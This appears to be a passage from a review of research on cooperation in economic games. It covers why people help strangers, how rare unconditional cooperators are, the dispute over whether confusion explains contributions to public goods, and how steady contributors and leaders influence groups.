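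In *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), Delton, Krasnow and colleagues accepted that flexible strategies might weaken selection for helping first, but maintained that selection would still favour it. That is true for the tit for tat partner in the example but not for the fully forgiving one. Zefferman later simulated repentant and forgiving strategies, and Raihani and Bshary report that these greatly reduced the advantage of helping first and sometimes reversed it.

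In *An independent replication*, a commentary on Zefferman's paper, Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied that this fits their model. In the simulations where one-off help failed to evolve, defecting first was the best move even in a relationship certain to last, so agents lost nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a short one. The argument thus depends on how people treat someone who refuses at first and cooperates later. If they usually forgive the refusal, there is little reason to help every stranger in case they meet again.

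### Can repeated encounters sustain cooperation at all?

Delton and Krasnow say they assumed reciprocity had evolved and studied what uncertainty adds. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) challenge that assumption. In their model, two players take turns giving any part of an endowment, rather than just choosing whether to help, and each gift doubles in value. Players respond to the size of their partner's last gift.

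Cooperation first evolves through players who start generously and give a little more than they received. Once everyone gives nearly the maximum, how strongly a player would respond to a small gift hardly matters, so this trait drifts. This leaves the population vulnerable to players who give more than they received after a small gift but less after a large one. Players who always give less than they received then displace them, and cooperation collapses. Raising the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 made little or no difference.

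When Efferson and colleagues combined repeated encounters with competition between groups, cooperation lasted under a wide range of conditions. Players evolved to be generous towards members of their own group and grudging towards outsiders. Ngenika and Perepka people in Papua New Guinea showed the same pattern when they played a one-off game. First movers gave more to members of their own group. Second movers tended to return more than they had received if the first mover was from their own group, and less if the first mover was from the other.

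The experiment supports the combined model over repetition alone, but it cannot show what conditions were like in the distant past. Efferson and colleagues acknowledge that those conditions may be impossible to verify. They think a psychology shaped by repeated encounters may be a necessary part of the explanation, but their results cast doubt on whether such encounters could have produced it without group competition.

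### People do tell the difference

Critics of the mismatch hypothesis point out that people adjust to their circumstances. Raihani and Bshary cite experiments in which people cooperate less when an interaction will not be repeated or is about to end. Even some fish adjust their cooperation to the likelihood of meeting again.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people cannot recognise a one-off encounter. It is weaker evidence against error management, which predicts that people will respond to clues but lean towards helping. Agents in the second set of simulations also treated the two kinds of game differently, cooperating in about 60 per cent of one-off games and 99 per cent of repeated ones. Delton and colleagues add that an experimenter's promise of anonymity often does not make participants more selfish, but a procedure that visibly guarantees it does. Some generosity in ordinary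 experiments may therefore come from participants' doubts that their choices will stay anonymous.

### Habits learned in daily life

People could also acquire the habit within their own lifetimes. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed this in 2012 as the social heuristics hypothesis. On this view, people whose daily lives reward cooperation should develop a heuristic, or rule of thumb, of cooperating. They should follow it when they decide quickly, but reflection should make them more selfish in a one-off game where selfishness pays. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* notes that this contradicts an old philosophical view that people are naturally selfish and social only through self-control.

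Rand, Greene and Nowak tested the prediction with a public goods game for four people, first online and then in a laboratory. They told some participants to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds. About half of the participants did not keep to these time limits. When the researchers excluded them, the quick group contributed more in both experiments. With everyone included, the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the two experiments.

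Excluding people who miss the time limits can by itself create a difference in contributions between the groups. People who decide quickly tend to contribute more even without time pressure. Removing slow deciders from the quick group therefore leaves more generous people in it, while nearly everyone in the delayed group remains.

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the laboratory experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 participants. Each person had $4 and could contribute to a pool that was doubled and shared equally among the group. About 66 per cent of the time-pressure group answered too late, and 7.5 per cent of the delayed group answered too early. The table compares the replication with the original and with Rand's 2016 meta-analysis. The figures show how much more the time-pressure group contributed than the delayed group, in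 percentage points of the maximum.

| | Everyone included | Only people who met the time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Original laboratory experiment | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Replication in 21 laboratories | −0.4 | 10.4 |
| Time-pressure studies in the 2016 meta-analysis | 1.3 | 4.3 |

Only the estimates in the first column preserve random assignment. In that column, the replication's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.6 to 1.9, so telling people to hurry had little or no effect on average. The original estimate was also too imprecise to exclude zero. Because so many people ignored the time limit, the replication does not show whether time pressure would matter if everyone obeyed the limit.

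Supporters of the hypothesis can also argue that people who have played many such games may have learned that cooperating in them does not benefit the player. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (Cone and Rand, 2014) reports earlier evidence that experience weakens the effect. But when Bouwmeester and colleagues excluded experienced participants, the estimate was −2.2 points, which is no closer to the prediction. Cone and Rand found that time pressure raised contributions when they described the game as a competition, but not when they used the standard description.

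Rand's meta-analysis of 51 studies, with 15,850 participants and several ways of encouraging intuition, found a positive link between intuition and cooperation in games where the selfish choice always earns more. But *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports that researchers unconnected with Rand's group carried out 12 of the 27 studies that manipulated decision time, and none of the 12 found a positive effect. The paper's own experiment, designed to make more people obey the time limits, did find one. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, participants in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated less under extreme time pressure. They had to read the instructions under that pressure as well as decide, so they could not think the game over beforehand.

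The evidence for a general effect of haste is therefore weak, which counts against the claim that people cooperate on impulse and become selfish on reflection. People could still have a carried-over habit of helping strangers that is just as strong after a minute's thought. In Delton and colleagues' first set of simulations, careful reasoning about the odds did not make agents selfish.

### Helping without looking

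People may also benefit from helping without calculating what they would lose, if others can tell that they haven't calculated. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak modelled this idea in 2015 as "cooperation without looking". One player can check how much they would lose by helping before deciding whether to help, while the other watches and can end the relationship.

Suppose a helper gains 3 points from each round of a partnership, but loses 1 point by helping on most occasions and 21 on one occasion in twenty. The average loss is 2, which leaves an average net gain of 1 a round, or 9 over nine more rounds. A person who checks and finds that they would lose 21 will refuse, because the rest of the relationship is worth only 9. Someone who never checks expects to lose only 2, so they have reason to help every time. If being let down on the 21-point occasions would be disastrous, a partner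 will prefer the person who does not check.

A reputation for helping without calculation is a sign of trustworthiness, and could reward people who sincerely do not think about what they give up by helping. In an anonymous one-off game nobody can see whether a player hesitated, so the habit would again be carried over from repeated encounters. Someone with this habit could still pay attention to how the other person behaves, and drop a friend who never helps.

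### After a refusal

Most of these arguments concern help to a stranger who has not yet had a chance to reciprocate. Delton and colleagues say in their reply that they wanted to explain generosity on the first move with a new partner. Their cooperative agents play tit for tat or something stricter. The researchers chose these strategies because unconditional cooperation cannot evolve even if every interaction is repeated. Such an agent loses 1 unit to a partner who never helps. Someone who helps the same partner for ten rounds loses 10 units, and the model explains only the first.

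Uncertainty about whether a stranger reciprocates justifies little patience after a refusal. Suppose half of strangers are reciprocators who fail to help by mistake 5 per cent of the time, and the rest never help. After one refusal, the chance that the stranger is a reciprocator falls from 50 per cent to 4.8 per cent. This is below 1 in 18, so helping again is not worthwhile even if the two are certain to meet for nine more rounds. If reciprocators fail 10 per cent of the time, the chance after one refusal is 9 per cent, which justifies another attempt. After two refusals, it is 1 per cent. More patience makes sense with someone who is sick or injured, because their failure to help is weak evidence of what they will do once they recover.

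Raihani and Bshary cite evidence that people quickly adapt their everyday rules of thumb to the conditions of an experiment. A learned habit that is slow to change could therefore explain a few more rounds of help, but it does not explain well why someone who understands the game keeps contributing after seeing the others contribute nothing round after round.

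## How many people support free riders, and whether they know what it costs

Few people keep helping once they expect nothing from others. Estimates of the share of unconditional cooperators range from under 1 to about 20 per cent, mostly because researchers count different things. It is unclear whether these people understand the games they play, and researchers have disagreed for decades about how many contributions come from misunderstanding the payoffs.

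### Asking about every case in advance

A player who puts 10 tokens into a common pool may be willing to support free riders, or may expect the other players to give 10 tokens too. With the strategy method, experimenters distinguish these players by asking everyone in advance what they would contribute for each possible choice by the others. Fischbacher and colleagues applied the method to the public goods game in 2001, and many researchers have since copied their procedure. *Identifying discrete behavioural types* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2018) describes the procedure and reanalyses six experiments that used it.

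Participants play once, in anonymous groups of four, with the same payoffs as in the four-player game described earlier. Each person first states a single contribution. They then fill in a table with 21 rows, one for every average from 0 to 20 tokens that the other three might contribute. Three members contribute the single amount they stated. The fourth contributes the amount in the row of their table that matches the average of the other three. Nobody knows beforehand whose table will be used, so any answer may affect real earnings.

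The row for an average of zero measures support for free riders directly, because any tokens given there benefit three people who contributed nothing.

Fischbacher and colleagues had only 44 participants, but Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation: Review and refinement*, collected 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern, and free riding was also frequent. People who gave more than a minimal amount regardless of what others gave were "very rare".

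Of the 551 people in Fallucchi and colleagues' data, who include the original 44 participants, only 5 (0.9 per cent) gave all 20 tokens in every row. Another 86 gave nothing in any row, and 44 matched the others' average exactly. Most of the rest are hard to summarise, since 381 people filled in a table that matched no one else's.

### How the rules of classification change the count

People fill in their tables in many different ways, so the number of people of each type depends on how researchers define the types. Under Fischbacher and colleagues' rules, a free rider must enter zero in all 21 rows. A conditional cooperator is anyone whose contributions rise with the others' average closely enough to pass a strict statistical test. The test does not depend on how much the person gives. Someone whose contribution rises steadily from 10 tokens when the others give nothing to 20 when the others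 give everything counts as a conditional cooperator, even though they would give half their tokens to a group of complete free riders.

Fallucchi and colleagues instead used an algorithm that groups people with similar tables. Under the original rules, 16 per cent of the people in their data are free riders, but the cluster whose members typically give nothing contains 26 per cent, because it includes 55 people who gave something in at least one row. The algorithm also divides most conditional cooperators into a strong group, who roughly match the others, and a weak group, who give about half as much as the others.

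A leftover cluster of 91 people (16.5 per cent) gave, on average, about half their tokens in every row. Some gave most or all of their tokens whatever the others did, but others in the cluster followed different patterns. The share of people in these data who give steadily and substantially is therefore probably between 1 and 16 per cent, and Thöni and Volk's larger collection suggests it is near the bottom of that range.

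Conditional cooperators can also end up supporting a lone free rider when the rest of the group gives generously. These tables cannot show how willingly they do so, because each row refers only to the other members' average contribution.

### Studies that find more unconditional cooperators

Kurzban and Houser (2005), in *Experiments investigating cooperative types in humans*, classified people by how much they gave in a group game and how they reacted to the group's total. According to The Economist's *Games people play* (2005), groups of four strangers made initial contributions to a pool over a computer network, then took turns raising or lowering them. The game stopped after a random number of turns, and the experimenters doubled the pool and shared it equally.

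Of the 84 participants, 63 per cent were reciprocators, 20 per cent were free riders and 13 per cent (11 people) were cooperators. A later review, *When cooperation begets cooperation*, gives the share of cooperators as 25 per cent, but that cannot be right if the other two figures are, because the total would exceed 100 per cent. The 13 per cent figure also agrees with The Economist's report that 81 of the 84 people, or 96 per cent, fell clearly into one of the three types.

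Kurzban and Houser then put people whose types they knew into new groups, and most of the participants' behaviour stayed much the same. So the cooperators were not giving by random error, although a lasting misunderstanding of the game would produce the same consistency. The three types also earned about the same on average, but with only 11 cooperators, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

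People may fall into less distinct types outside the laboratory. *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives* describes members who usually gave more help than they received and others who usually gave less. Many switched roles from one order to the next, and even the habitual helpers benefited from others' help in most orders.

The highest estimate comes from *Neural traits characterize unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators, and noncooperators in group‐based cooperation* (Baumgartner, Dahinden and colleagues, 2019). In the study, 133 people played a single public goods game in groups of four, with 20 points each and a pool that doubled in value. They then guessed the average contribution of the other three. An algorithm sorted participants by their contributions alone.

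| Cluster | Share of participants | Average contribution | Average guess about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19.5% | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Middle | 56.4% | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| Low | 24.1% | 2.3 | 6.9 |

Baumgartner and colleagues call the high cluster unconditional cooperators because they gave more than they expected from others and their contributions did not rise significantly with their guesses. Both findings are weaker evidence than they seem. People who give nearly everything cannot expect others to give much more, so a gap in this direction was likely. And because almost all 26 people gave close to the maximum, there was little variation in contributions for their guesses to explain.

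These people did not expect to support free riders, either. Someone who gives 19 points when the others each give 13.4 ends with 30.6, well above the 20 they started with. If the others gave nothing, the same contribution would leave them with 10.5, but nobody asked them what they would do in that case.

Baumgartner and colleagues also recorded participants' resting brain activity some weeks before or after the game. Conditional cooperators showed more activity than the high cluster in a part of the prefrontal cortex that other studies link to self-control. The researchers speculate that conditional cooperators share the urge to give but hold it back to avoid being exploited. The difference was modest, explaining about 5 per cent of the variance.

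### Cooperating with an expected defector

Asking people what they expect their partner to do is more informative when they expect the partner to defect. In *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2017), 162 Spanish students played ten one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, with partners drawn at random each time. If both players cooperated, each earned 20 euros, and if both defected, each earned 10. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned nothing and the defector earned 28. Before each game, students predicted their partner's choice, and they earned money for correct predictions.

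The researchers divided the students into more and less altruistic halves, based on a dictator game the students had played earlier. The more altruistic students cooperated while expecting defection in 2.8 per cent of their decisions, and the less altruistic students did so in 1.5 per cent. Together, these were about 34 of 1,620 decisions. By comparison, Palfrey and Prisbrey's participants made plain mistakes in 4 per cent of the cases where contributing was in their own interest.

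The measure can both overcount and undercount unconditional cooperation. A student who thought there was a 40 per cent chance of cooperation had to predict defection, so some of these few choices may have been made in the hope of cooperation rather than unconditionally. The count also excludes students who would have cooperated with anyone but expected cooperation.

Another result from the same experiment avoids this problem. The researchers divided the students into four groups by altruism and reasoning ability. Three of the groups, with 120 students in total, each had at least one game in which no member cooperated, so none of those 120 students cooperated in all ten games. The fourth group, which had high altruism and low reasoning scores, had no such game. It was also the most optimistic about its partners.

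The table brings the counts together.

| Study | What counts as unconditional cooperation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fallucchi and colleagues | Giving everything at every level of giving by others | 0.9% of people |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues | Cooperating while predicting that the partner will defect | 1.5% to 2.8% of decisions |
| Kurzban and Houser | Giving most of one's tokens whatever the group gives | 13% of people |
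| Baumgartner and colleagues | Belonging to the cluster with the highest contributions | 19.5% of people |

The estimates fall as participants are asked more directly whether they would support someone who gives nothing. But the low figures have their own bias, because a table with 21 rows may suggest to participants that their answers should vary, which would lead to some steady givers being counted as conditional ones.

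### Giving to people who cannot give back

Many of the same Spanish students gave money to people who could not reciprocate. In the dictator game, each student had 10 euros and could give any part of it to an anonymous person who would otherwise receive nothing from the task. About 80 per cent gave something, and the average gift was 2 euros. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues cite Christoph Engel's meta-analysis of dictator games, in which people gave away 28 per cent of the money on average.

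Giving was common in the dictator game, but students almost never cooperated with partners they expected to defect, although helping a defector did more good for each euro given up. Each euro given in the dictator game raised the recipient's earnings by one euro, while a student who cooperated with a defector gave up 10 euros and raised the partner's earnings by 18.

The size of the sacrifice is one reason for the difference. Dictators could give as little as 10 cents, and no student gave away the full 10 euros, but cooperating with a defector meant losing all 10 euros the student would otherwise have earned. A dictator also starts out with more than the recipient, so a small gift narrows the gap, whereas helping a defector leaves the helper with nothing and the defector with 28 euros. People who dislike inequality would therefore give as dictators but refuse to help a defector.

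The recipients also differ, since one is unable to help and the other is presumably unwilling. Because the two games differ in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot show how much each difference matters. Together, though, their results do rule out the simple account that people either care about strangers or don't.

### Playing against computers

Researchers who suspect confusion often replace the other players with computers. People cannot care about a computer's welfare, so contributing to a pool shared with computers only loses them money. Houser and Kurzban used this method in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002) to separate social motives from mistakes.

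Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, used the strategy method to compare how people played with computers and with each other. People divided into the same types in both games, and individuals tended to behave similarly in both. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more. The control questions that experimenters usually ask before a game to check understanding did not guarantee that people understood it.

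Katuščák and Miklánek (2018) report in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Goods Games?* that about half of the players in these games are conditional cooperators even when their partners are computers. They also list features of the standard instructions that Burton-Chellew and colleagues blame for players' confusion. The instructions call contributing "investing", which suggests a venture that succeeds if others join in. Only one of the four standard control questions illustrates the conflict between the player's own interest and the group's. Players also fill in a table with a separate answer for each level of giving, which implies that the answers should differ.

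Katuščák and Miklánek tried to measure how much of conditional cooperation comes from such sources. Each participant had 10 tokens, and every token contributed gave each of the four group members 0.75. Participants filled in four tables like those in the strategy method. In all four, the other group members were real people who would receive the money, and the tables differed only in what the number at the head of each row meant.

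| The number in each row is the average of | Motives that could make contributions rise with it |
|---|---|
| Three random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution | Confusion, anchoring |
| The other members' contributions, set at random by computer | The same, plus inequality aversion |
| The other members' contributions, copied from people outside the group | The same, plus conformity |
| The other members' own chosen contributions | The same, plus reciprocity |

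Anchoring means letting an irrelevant number influence a decision. Contributions rose clearly with the number even when it was irrelevant. Anchoring accounted for about two thirds of the usual effect, inequality aversion for a quarter, conformity for a tenth, and reciprocity for almost none.

This does not mean that two thirds of contributions were mistakes, because the experiment explains only why giving rises with the number in the row. People who gave 5 tokens in every row could have done so out of concern for the other members. Filling in several similar tables may also have led people to repeat an earlier pattern. But if the result holds, some people whom researchers count as conditional cooperators hardly respond to others at all.

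Giving to computers does not prove misunderstanding, either. Participants may wonder who ends up with the computers' earnings. A habit of helping from daily life might also persist with a computer, as it does with a stranger they will never meet again. Burton-Chellew and Guérin themselves suggest that people may mistake the game for one in which the best choice depends on what others do, because such situations are more common outside the laboratory. This kind of confusion is hard to distinguish from a misapplied habit.

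### The dispute over training

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, tried to remove confusion by training participants more thoroughly and requiring them to answer every quiz question correctly before playing. Afterwards, only 2.5 per cent in one experiment and 4 per cent in the other failed a question about how to maximise their own payoff. People gave significantly more to humans than to computers, and the mix of player types differed between games with humans and games with computers. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences drive contributions to humans, and suggested that people who gave to computers may have been following social norms.

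Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that Wang and colleagues had also asked Burton-Chellew and colleagues' question in the second experiment, and that 74 per cent of participants got it wrong despite having passed the quiz.

The two questions test different things. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to maximise their own benefit if the others have contributed 30 units, and the answer is zero. The other question was whether the amount that maximises a player's earnings depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, because that amount is always zero. A person could learn the right answer for one case without realising that it holds in every case. Strømland and colleagues add that some people may think their choice can influence what others do in the same round.

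Wang and colleagues did not regard the failed question as directly relevant to whether people misunderstood the game, and they found no significant link between people's answers to it and their types. Strømland and colleagues replied that 72 participants were too few to detect one. If 74 per cent answered wrongly, only about 19 people answered correctly. Strømland and colleagues also cited an experiment with 2,042 participants, about 40 per cent of whom failed a question similar to Wang and colleagues', even though they too had passed a quiz. In that experiment, the mix of types differed substantially between participants who were confused and those who were not.

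Toke Fosgaard and Erik Wengström, two of the researchers behind the larger experiment, raised further objections in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (2024). Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so their experiments could not show that the extra training reduced confusion. Their participants also still gave substantial amounts to computers. Fosgaard and Wengström prefer a six-question test that pays participants for correct answers and covers both the choice that is best for the player and the choice that is best for the group. Using this test, they found that the amount of confusion changes when the instructions describe taking from a shared pool instead of giving to it.

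Wang and colleagues answered both letters, in *Reply to Strømland et al.* (2024) and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (2024), arguing that researchers should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. That is good advice for new experiments, but it does not settle how much of the giving in earlier experiments came from people who misunderstood them.

The dispute over misunderstanding is mainly about conditional cooperators, who are the majority, but it matters even more for the few people who give unconditionally. Wang and colleagues' lowest estimate of misunderstanding is 2.5 per cent, nearly three times the share of people who gave everything in every row of Fallucchi and colleagues' data. A settled belief that contributing is profitable would produce the same answer in all 21 rows, whereas momentary slips would not.

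### Telling people the answer

Granulo and colleagues, in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some of their 93 participants directly that contributing nothing would maximise their own income whatever the others did, and that the group would earn the most if everyone contributed everything. They also said that people who contributed more than the others would end up with less. The rest of the participants received standard instructions.

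The explanation made no statistically significant difference. Informed participants gave an average of 8.0 of their 20 tokens, compared with 9.2 in the other group. Conditional cooperators made up 67 per cent of the informed group and 60 per cent of the other. Granulo and colleagues concluded that confusion is unlikely to explain the usual pattern of contributions.

Their experiment is better evidence that people still give after a clear explanation than that confusion has no effect. It was large enough to reliably detect only a fall of about 3.8 tokens or more, which is 40 per cent of the standard group's average. The informed group's answers to the control questions were also not statistically significantly better, so the explanation may not have improved their understanding much. Still, people who had just read that giving nothing would earn them the most gave two fifths of their tokens.

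### Learning from one's own earnings

Contributions usually fall when people play the game repeatedly. This could be because conditional cooperators react to others giving less than they had hoped, or because confused players learn that contributing loses them money. Ordinary experiments cannot separate these explanations, because players see both what the others gave and what they themselves earned.

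In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) showed different groups different information. Their 616 participants played nine rounds in fixed groups of four.

| Information after each round | Groups | Fall in contributions per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | About 1.0 |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 |
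| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 |
| Both | 40 | About 3.4 |

Contributions fell significantly faster when players were shown their own earnings as well as the others' contributions. Players who fully understood the game could have worked out their earnings from the contributions, so seeing them should have made no difference. This is good evidence that many players were learning how the payoffs worked.

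The evidence that people ignored one another is weaker. Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster among players who saw what others gave than among players who saw nothing. The difference was not statistically significant, but its 95 per cent confidence interval extends to 2.2 points, more than the 1.7-point gap between seeing one's own earnings and seeing others' contributions. Seeing their earnings could also affect people who already understand the game, by reminding them of what they are giving up.

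Other studies have reached conflicting conclusions about why cooperation falls. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared data from 237 published games and favoured learning as the explanation. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compares ordinary play with a version that gave players little information, and concludes that simple learning cannot produce the pattern that researchers attribute to conditional cooperators.

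Burton-Chellew and Guérin also had everyone play one round with computers. The computers chose at random, and participants knew that nobody else would gain or lose. Even so, 82 per cent contributed something, and the average contribution was 41 per cent of their tokens. The average was about 47 per cent when they started playing with people. On these figures, knowing that real people would benefit raised contributions only slightly. But everyone played with computers first, so some participants may have carried their first choice into the game with people.

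After the games, only 25 per cent correctly said that the most profitable contribution does not depend on what others give. Of the rest, 86 per cent had contributed to the computers in the first round, but so had 69 per cent of the people who answered correctly, and about half of them still did when they played with computers again at the end. Either they knew the right answer without applying it, or they had some reason to contribute other than earnings or other people's welfare.

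Burton-Chellew and Guérin then asked 568 of the participants what had motivated them when they played with people. Of these, 54 per cent chose making as much money as possible for themselves, 6 per cent chose making more than others, and 28 per cent chose avoiding unequal outcomes. The remaining 12 per cent said they had wanted the group to earn as much as possible, even if they earned less themselves. That is close to Kurzban and Houser's 13 per cent of cooperators, but a person can endorse this motive without being willing to act on it when nobody else contributes.

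### Giving that ignores the benefit

If contributors weigh their own loss against others' gain, they should give more when each token does more good. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024) tested this in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*. Participants in groups of four each made a single decision, some with a return of 0.4 to each member for every token contributed and others with a return of 0.8.

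Doubling the return reduces the giver's loss on each unit from 0.6 to 0.2 and doubles the other three members' combined gain from 1.2 to 2.4. A pure altruist with a constant prosocial weight needs a weight above one half to contribute at the lower return, but only above one twelfth at the higher one. Contributions were 0.7 percentage points lower at the higher return, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6.4 points lower to 5.0 points higher, although pure altruism of this kind predicts a sharp rise. Average contributions were between 40 and 50 per cent in all versions, among both students and the British public.

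Struwe and colleagues ran another experiment in which each group also had four members who benefited from the shared good but could not contribute to it. Again, doubling the return made no clear difference to how much the contributors gave.

Altruists who calculated the payoffs would respond to changes in the return, and so would selfish players who make fewer mistakes when mistakes lose them more. The results fit people who have not worked out the payoffs, but they also fit people who follow a simple rule such as giving about half. People do respond to higher returns in repeated games and in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, so they may fail to respond only when they play this game once and cannot compare different returns.

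### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would focus on participants who know that the other three members have contributed nothing. Researchers would randomly assign them to play with humans or computers, and tell them plainly who, if anyone, receives the computers' earnings. They would also randomly assign participants to ordinary instructions or thorough training, the comparison that Fosgaard and Wengström found missing. Everyone would then take a paid test that included both disputed questions. This design could distinguish between the main explanations because they predict different results.

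| Why people contribute when others give nothing | Effect of human partners instead of computers | Effect of thorough training |
|---|---|---|
| They misunderstand the payoffs | Little or none | Contributions fall |
| They care about the others' earnings | Contributions rise | Little or none |
| They follow a habit or a fixed rule | Probably little | Probably little |

The comparison should include everyone, whatever their test results, to avoid the kind of bias that exclusions can create in time-pressure experiments.

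Such an experiment would have to be large because the behaviour is rare. If 5 per cent of well-trained people contributed heavily to human free riders and 2 per cent did so with computers, the experiment would need about 590 people in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be roughly eight times the size of Wang and colleagues' second experiment, which had 72 participants.

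Another condition would show whether people distinguish free riders from those who are unable to help. In some groups the other three members would have chosen to give nothing, and in others they would have had 20 tokens that the rules did not let them contribute. Everyone would be equally well off in both cases, so if people gave more to members who could not contribute, they would be responding to the reason those members gave nothing. Comparing dictator games with prisoner's dilemmas cannot isolate this response.

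## What a steady contributor does to the rest of the group

People who contribute no matter what others do are rare, but one of them could change how a whole group behaves. Most people in public goods games are conditional cooperators, meaning they contribute if others do, so a steady contributor might lead them to contribute too. The others might also notice that this person never retaliates, and take advantage.

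Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, recount several early experiments with pairs which suggested that steady cooperators get exploited. In one from 1960, participants took advantage of partners who always cooperated. In another from 1965, unconditional cooperation worked at first, but participants who realised that nothing would provoke their partner tended to switch to steady defection. Unlike a pair, a larger group can include conditional cooperators, who can respond to the steady contributor even if a free rider does not.

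### Groups with someone who always gives

Weber and Murnighan looked for this effect in groups of four. In three of their four studies, each member received 60 units a round and either kept them all or gave them all up. Giving them up paid 40 units to every member, including the giver, so the giver lost 20 and each of the other three gained 40.

An initial analysis of other researchers' data covered 35 six-round games. In 9 of them, at least one person gave in every round. The other members of those groups gave 1.96 times on average in the last four rounds, compared with 1.34 times in groups without a steady contributor. Steady contributors earned $7.45, less than the $8.08 their group mates earned but more than the $5.93 average in the other groups.

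A second data set covered 108 economics students who could give any part of their tokens in each of ten rounds. Weber and Murnighan counted anyone who gave something in every round as a steady contributor. The other members of groups with a steady contributor again gave more often, but they gave larger amounts only when each token returned 0.75 to every member, not when it returned 0.30.

These data cannot show who influenced whom, because a conditional cooperator whose group happens to cooperate will also give in every round and look like a steady contributor. Weber and Murnighan therefore ran two experiments in which a confederate, someone working for the experimenters, joined some groups and gave in all 20 rounds. Everyone could see each member's past choices but not their identity.

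In the first experiment, with 48 students, the confederate's group mates gave 9.5 times in the last 16 rounds, compared with 6.95 times in the control groups. In the second, with 69 participants, they gave 12.3 times when the confederate was introduced as a PhD student and 9.7 times when introduced as a part-time secretary. Members of control groups without a steady contributor gave 4.0 times.

That last comparison exaggerates the effect. Seven real participants, spread across five of the nine control groups, gave in every round, and Weber and Murnighan moved those five groups into a separate category. In the first experiment they also left out a control group in which one member had given in each of the first 18 rounds and the others had nearly always given too. Setting aside the most cooperative control groups undoes the random assignment that made these studies experiments. The table includes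 all these groups as controls and uses the published averages to show how often real participants gave in the last 16 rounds.

| | Control groups as reported | All control groups | Groups with a confederate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 6.95 | About 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Second experiment | 4.0 | About 8.9 | About 11.1 |

Groups with a confederate still gave more in both experiments, but the differences were much smaller. With 14 groups in one experiment and 20 in the other, either difference could easily be due to chance.

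The confederates' earnings change less. They averaged 2,315 units in the first experiment, and 2,633 (PhD student) or 2,312 (secretary) in the second. Judging from the payoffs, members of all the control groups averaged about 2,300 and 2,400 in the two experiments. These results support Weber and Murnighan's conclusion that steady contributors do not suffer for their generosity, but they are only weak evidence that contributors gain from it.

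### How much others must respond

Steady contributors never earn more than the rest of their own group, but they can earn more than they would have if they had given less. In Weber and Murnighan's game, a player loses 20 units with each contribution they make and gains 40 from each extra contribution someone else makes. A steady contributor therefore breaks even if every two of their contributions prompt one more from the rest of the group.

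This target is easy to reach because the return is high. If each token contributed returns m to every member, the giver needs (1 − m)/m extra tokens from others to break even on each token given. Here m is two thirds, so the giver needs half a token. In the four-player game used in the earlier sections, m is 0.4, and the giver needs 1.5 extra tokens.

### Giving first

Many experiments have tested a related kind of influence, in which one member contributes first and the others see the amount before they decide. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, combined the data from 14 such studies, all with randomly chosen leaders. Groups with a leader contributed 51 per cent of their tokens on average, and groups without one contributed 38 per cent. The difference lasted over time, although contributions fell in both kinds of group.

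Leaders gave 60 per cent of their tokens and followers 48 per cent, so leaders earned less than their followers. Eisenkopf and Kölpin call this the leader's curse. At these rates, a leader in the four-player game would end with 24.3 tokens and each follower with 26.7, compared with 24.5 for each member of a leaderless group. These figures agree with *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), which found that followers give about 79 per cent of what the leader gives and that leaders are usually no worse off than the average player in a leaderless group.

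Leaders in these studies could give little, and when they did, their followers did too. The results therefore show the effect of an early, visible contribution, but not the effect of continuing to give after others have stopped. The effect is weaker when the leader changes often, and Yu and Kocher (2020) found only a small effect when some members benefited more than others from the shared good.

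Setting an example can also influence people outside the laboratory. Jack and Recalde's *Local leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods* (2013) reports a field experiment in 52 Bolivian communities that were raising money for school materials. Residents gave more when their elected leaders had publicly made large contributions.

### How far the influence travels

If a steady contributor makes their neighbours more generous, those neighbours might in turn encourage their own. Suri and Watts (2011) tested this in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, using networks of 24 players who each had five neighbours. Players received 10 points in each of ten rounds, and every point contributed paid 0.4 points to the contributor and 0.4 to each neighbour.

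In 30 of the games, computer programs took four of the 24 places and gave either everything or nothing in every round. Suri and Watts did not tell participants about the programs, and placed the programs so that nearly every person had exactly one as a neighbour. People gave more when the programs gave everything and less when the programs gave nothing.

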